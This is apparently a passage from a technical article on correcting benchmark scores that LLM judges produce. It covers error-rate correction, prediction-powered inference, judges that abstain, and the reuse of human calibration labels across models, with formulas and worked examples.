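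The corrected score now contains chance error from three sources: the choice of the 1,000 answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues add them up:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the raw pass rate among n judged answers, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%. The published interval also includes small-sample adjustments. Treating the judge's verdicts as correct would give an interval of 45% to 51%, far from the true 30%.

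About two thirds of the variance inside the brackets comes from the estimate of specificity, so even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin of error would only fall from 11 points to just under 10.

The correction becomes unstable as the judge's accuracy approaches chance, because the formula divides every error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, J, also determines whether a model can learn from a faulty reward. When J is 0.6, an error of one point in the raw pass rate becomes 1.7 points. When sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, J is 0.1 and the same error becomes 10 points. When both are 50%, J is zero and the formula is undefined, because correct and incorrect answers pass equally often and the pass rate contains no information about the model.

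Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the calibration labels between incorrect and correct answers:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

The team starts with a pilot of perhaps ten answers of each type, estimates the rates, and divides the remaining labels accordingly. In the example, the rule gives 130 incorrect and 70 correct answers, for a margin of 11 points compared with 12 for an even split. The random sample of 140 and 60 does just as well and is easier to collect, since nobody knows which answers are correct until people grade them.

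### Better averages, noisier rankings

We can compare the two kinds of interval in simulations with the same error rates, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever the true score was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true scores where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

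Lee and colleagues then estimated the win rates of six old chatbots in Chatbot Arena, using people's votes as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the comparisons for calibration and repeated the test on 100 random splits. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

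The table shows how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of data for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. The correction helped only with four times as many labels.

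### When human labels do better alone

The 200 human labels in the example provide an estimate by themselves. People passed 60 of the 200 answers, or 30%, with a margin of 6.4 points, much narrower than the corrected score's 11. A team could match the corrected score's margin by having people grade 68 answers and not using the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated when using the judge gives a more precise score than human labels alone, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected score is more precise when the true score is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when it is between 6% and 94%. The judge helps most when the true score is near 50%, where a small human sample is least precise.

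None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one weak model met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the task matters as well as the judge. Better judges may not be enough on Chatbot Arena, where each label is a single user's vote and users often disagree.

### Prediction-powered inference

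Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines the two sources without dividing by J. It starts with the judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled answers. In the example, people passed 30% of the labelled answers and the judge passed 48%, a difference of −18 points. If the judge passes 50% of the other 1,000 answers, the estimate is 50 − 18 = 32%.

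With a poor judge, this can still be less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that depends on how well the judge predicts the labels:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

If the judge is no better than a coin toss, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The table shows margins of error, in percentage points, for a true score of 30%, with 200 human-labelled answers and 1,000 others scored only by the judge.

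| Sensitivity and specificity | Error-rate correction | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.4 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 10.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 37.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the untuned method is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, no method of this kind is more precise than the tuned version. They tested the tuned method and the error-rate correction on Claude Opus 4's win rates against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points with the error-rate correction. But by the usual formula, the human labels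 alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so these judges added little or no precision.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even unlimited verdicts multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the running example ρ² is 0.30, so the 200 labels can be worth at most about 287 labels. The paper also proves that the factor can't exceed two if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model answers correctly, which is likely when a new model is better than its judge. A judge can do better if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for instance because the judge has the official solution.

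Correcting a benchmark score also takes more human labels when the judge has to commit to a verdict. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the verdicts of Llama 3.1 405B with its probabilities, the same number of human labels gave a more precise estimate for every model they tested, though using the judge still less than doubled the labels' effective number for models of similar or greater ability. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that calibrating a judge's graded scores took substantially fewer labels than correcting its yes-or-no verdicts.

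### Answers without a verdict

These formulas all need a verdict on every answer. Dropping the answers on which a judge abstains can distort a single model's total, just as it can distort comparisons in a cascade.

Suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. A model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, so its true score is 80%. The judge makes no errors but abstains on 5% of the easy answers and 60% of the hard ones. That leaves 840 answers, of which 716 are correct, so the reported score is 85%. Counting the 160 abstentions as failures would give 72%.

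Benchmarks differ on how to score missing verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately distorted items, excludes items marked "N/A" from its scores and reports their share separately. That share was above 50% for some kinds of distortion. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that audit medical reasoning, counts a missing verdict as wrong. This makes sense when the model giving the verdicts is the one under test. But when the judge is only used to grade another model, the same rule penalises that model for the judge's failure.

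Even scores that go missing by accident may not be missing at random. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), missing scores clustered in particular judges and measures, and rerunning the missing items on the local judges produced the same gaps. But at most 0.6% of one such judge's scores were missing, too few to move an average much.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data and estimates the score a system would have got if it had not been allowed to abstain. If the system always abstains on certain inputs, its answers to the rest can't determine this score, because it might do arbitrarily badly on the ones it skips. The score can be estimated if every input has some chance of getting an answer. A team that controls its judge can meet this condition by forcing a verdict on a random tenth of the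 items the judge would skip, then count each of those verdicts ten times when computing the score.

Having people grade a random sample of the skipped answers also works. In the example, 84 of the 160 skipped answers are correct. If people grade 40 of the 160, the team can estimate the share that is correct and add that share of the 160 to the total. Sampling adds a margin of error of only about 2.5 points to the total.

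### Old labels and new models

With prediction-powered inference, a team can't label one calibration set and reuse it for every new model, because the difference between the human and judge pass rates depends on how good the model is. Suppose the next model's true score is 60% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 66% of its answers. Subtracting the old difference of 18 points gives 48%, and the tuned method gives about 38%. The error-rate correction gives the correct 60%, calculated as (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6.

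*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports the same trade-off in an experiment. When the share of correct answers in the calibration set was too low or too high, its graded method was off by up to 14 points, while the error-rate correction stayed within one point on average.

But the judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, where the judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Suppose the judge would get 80 of 100 questions right. One model gets those 80 right plus 5 others, and a second gets the same 80 right plus 15 others. The judge passes 95 of the first model's answers, including 15 where the judge and the model are both wrong, but only 85 of the second model's. Among models that are right wherever the judge is right, raw scores completely reverse the true ranking.

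*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a less artificial example from biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points lower (95% interval 19 to 49 points lower). The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

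The study recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set. This check can rule out sharing but can't prove it safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' values of J did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still produced a 9-point gap between models that were practically tied. A team comparing closely matched models therefore needs labels for each one, which removes the main advantage of the error-rate correction. If only the judge's version or prompt changes, the team can rerun the judge on the answers already labelled, without paying for new labels.

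### What a corrected total leaves unsettled

Both methods assume the human labels are correct. If graders wrongly pass 5% of incorrect answers, a model with a true score of 30% gets a human pass rate of 33.5%, and the corrected score will approach 33.5% rather than 30% as the team collects more labels. On indeterminate items, the corrected score reflects whichever reading of the instructions the graders happened to choose.

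The individual verdicts also stay uncorrected. In the running example, 210 of the judge's 480 passes are wrong. If the team uses the passed answers as training data, about 44% of that data will be wrong, even if the benchmark score is exactly right.
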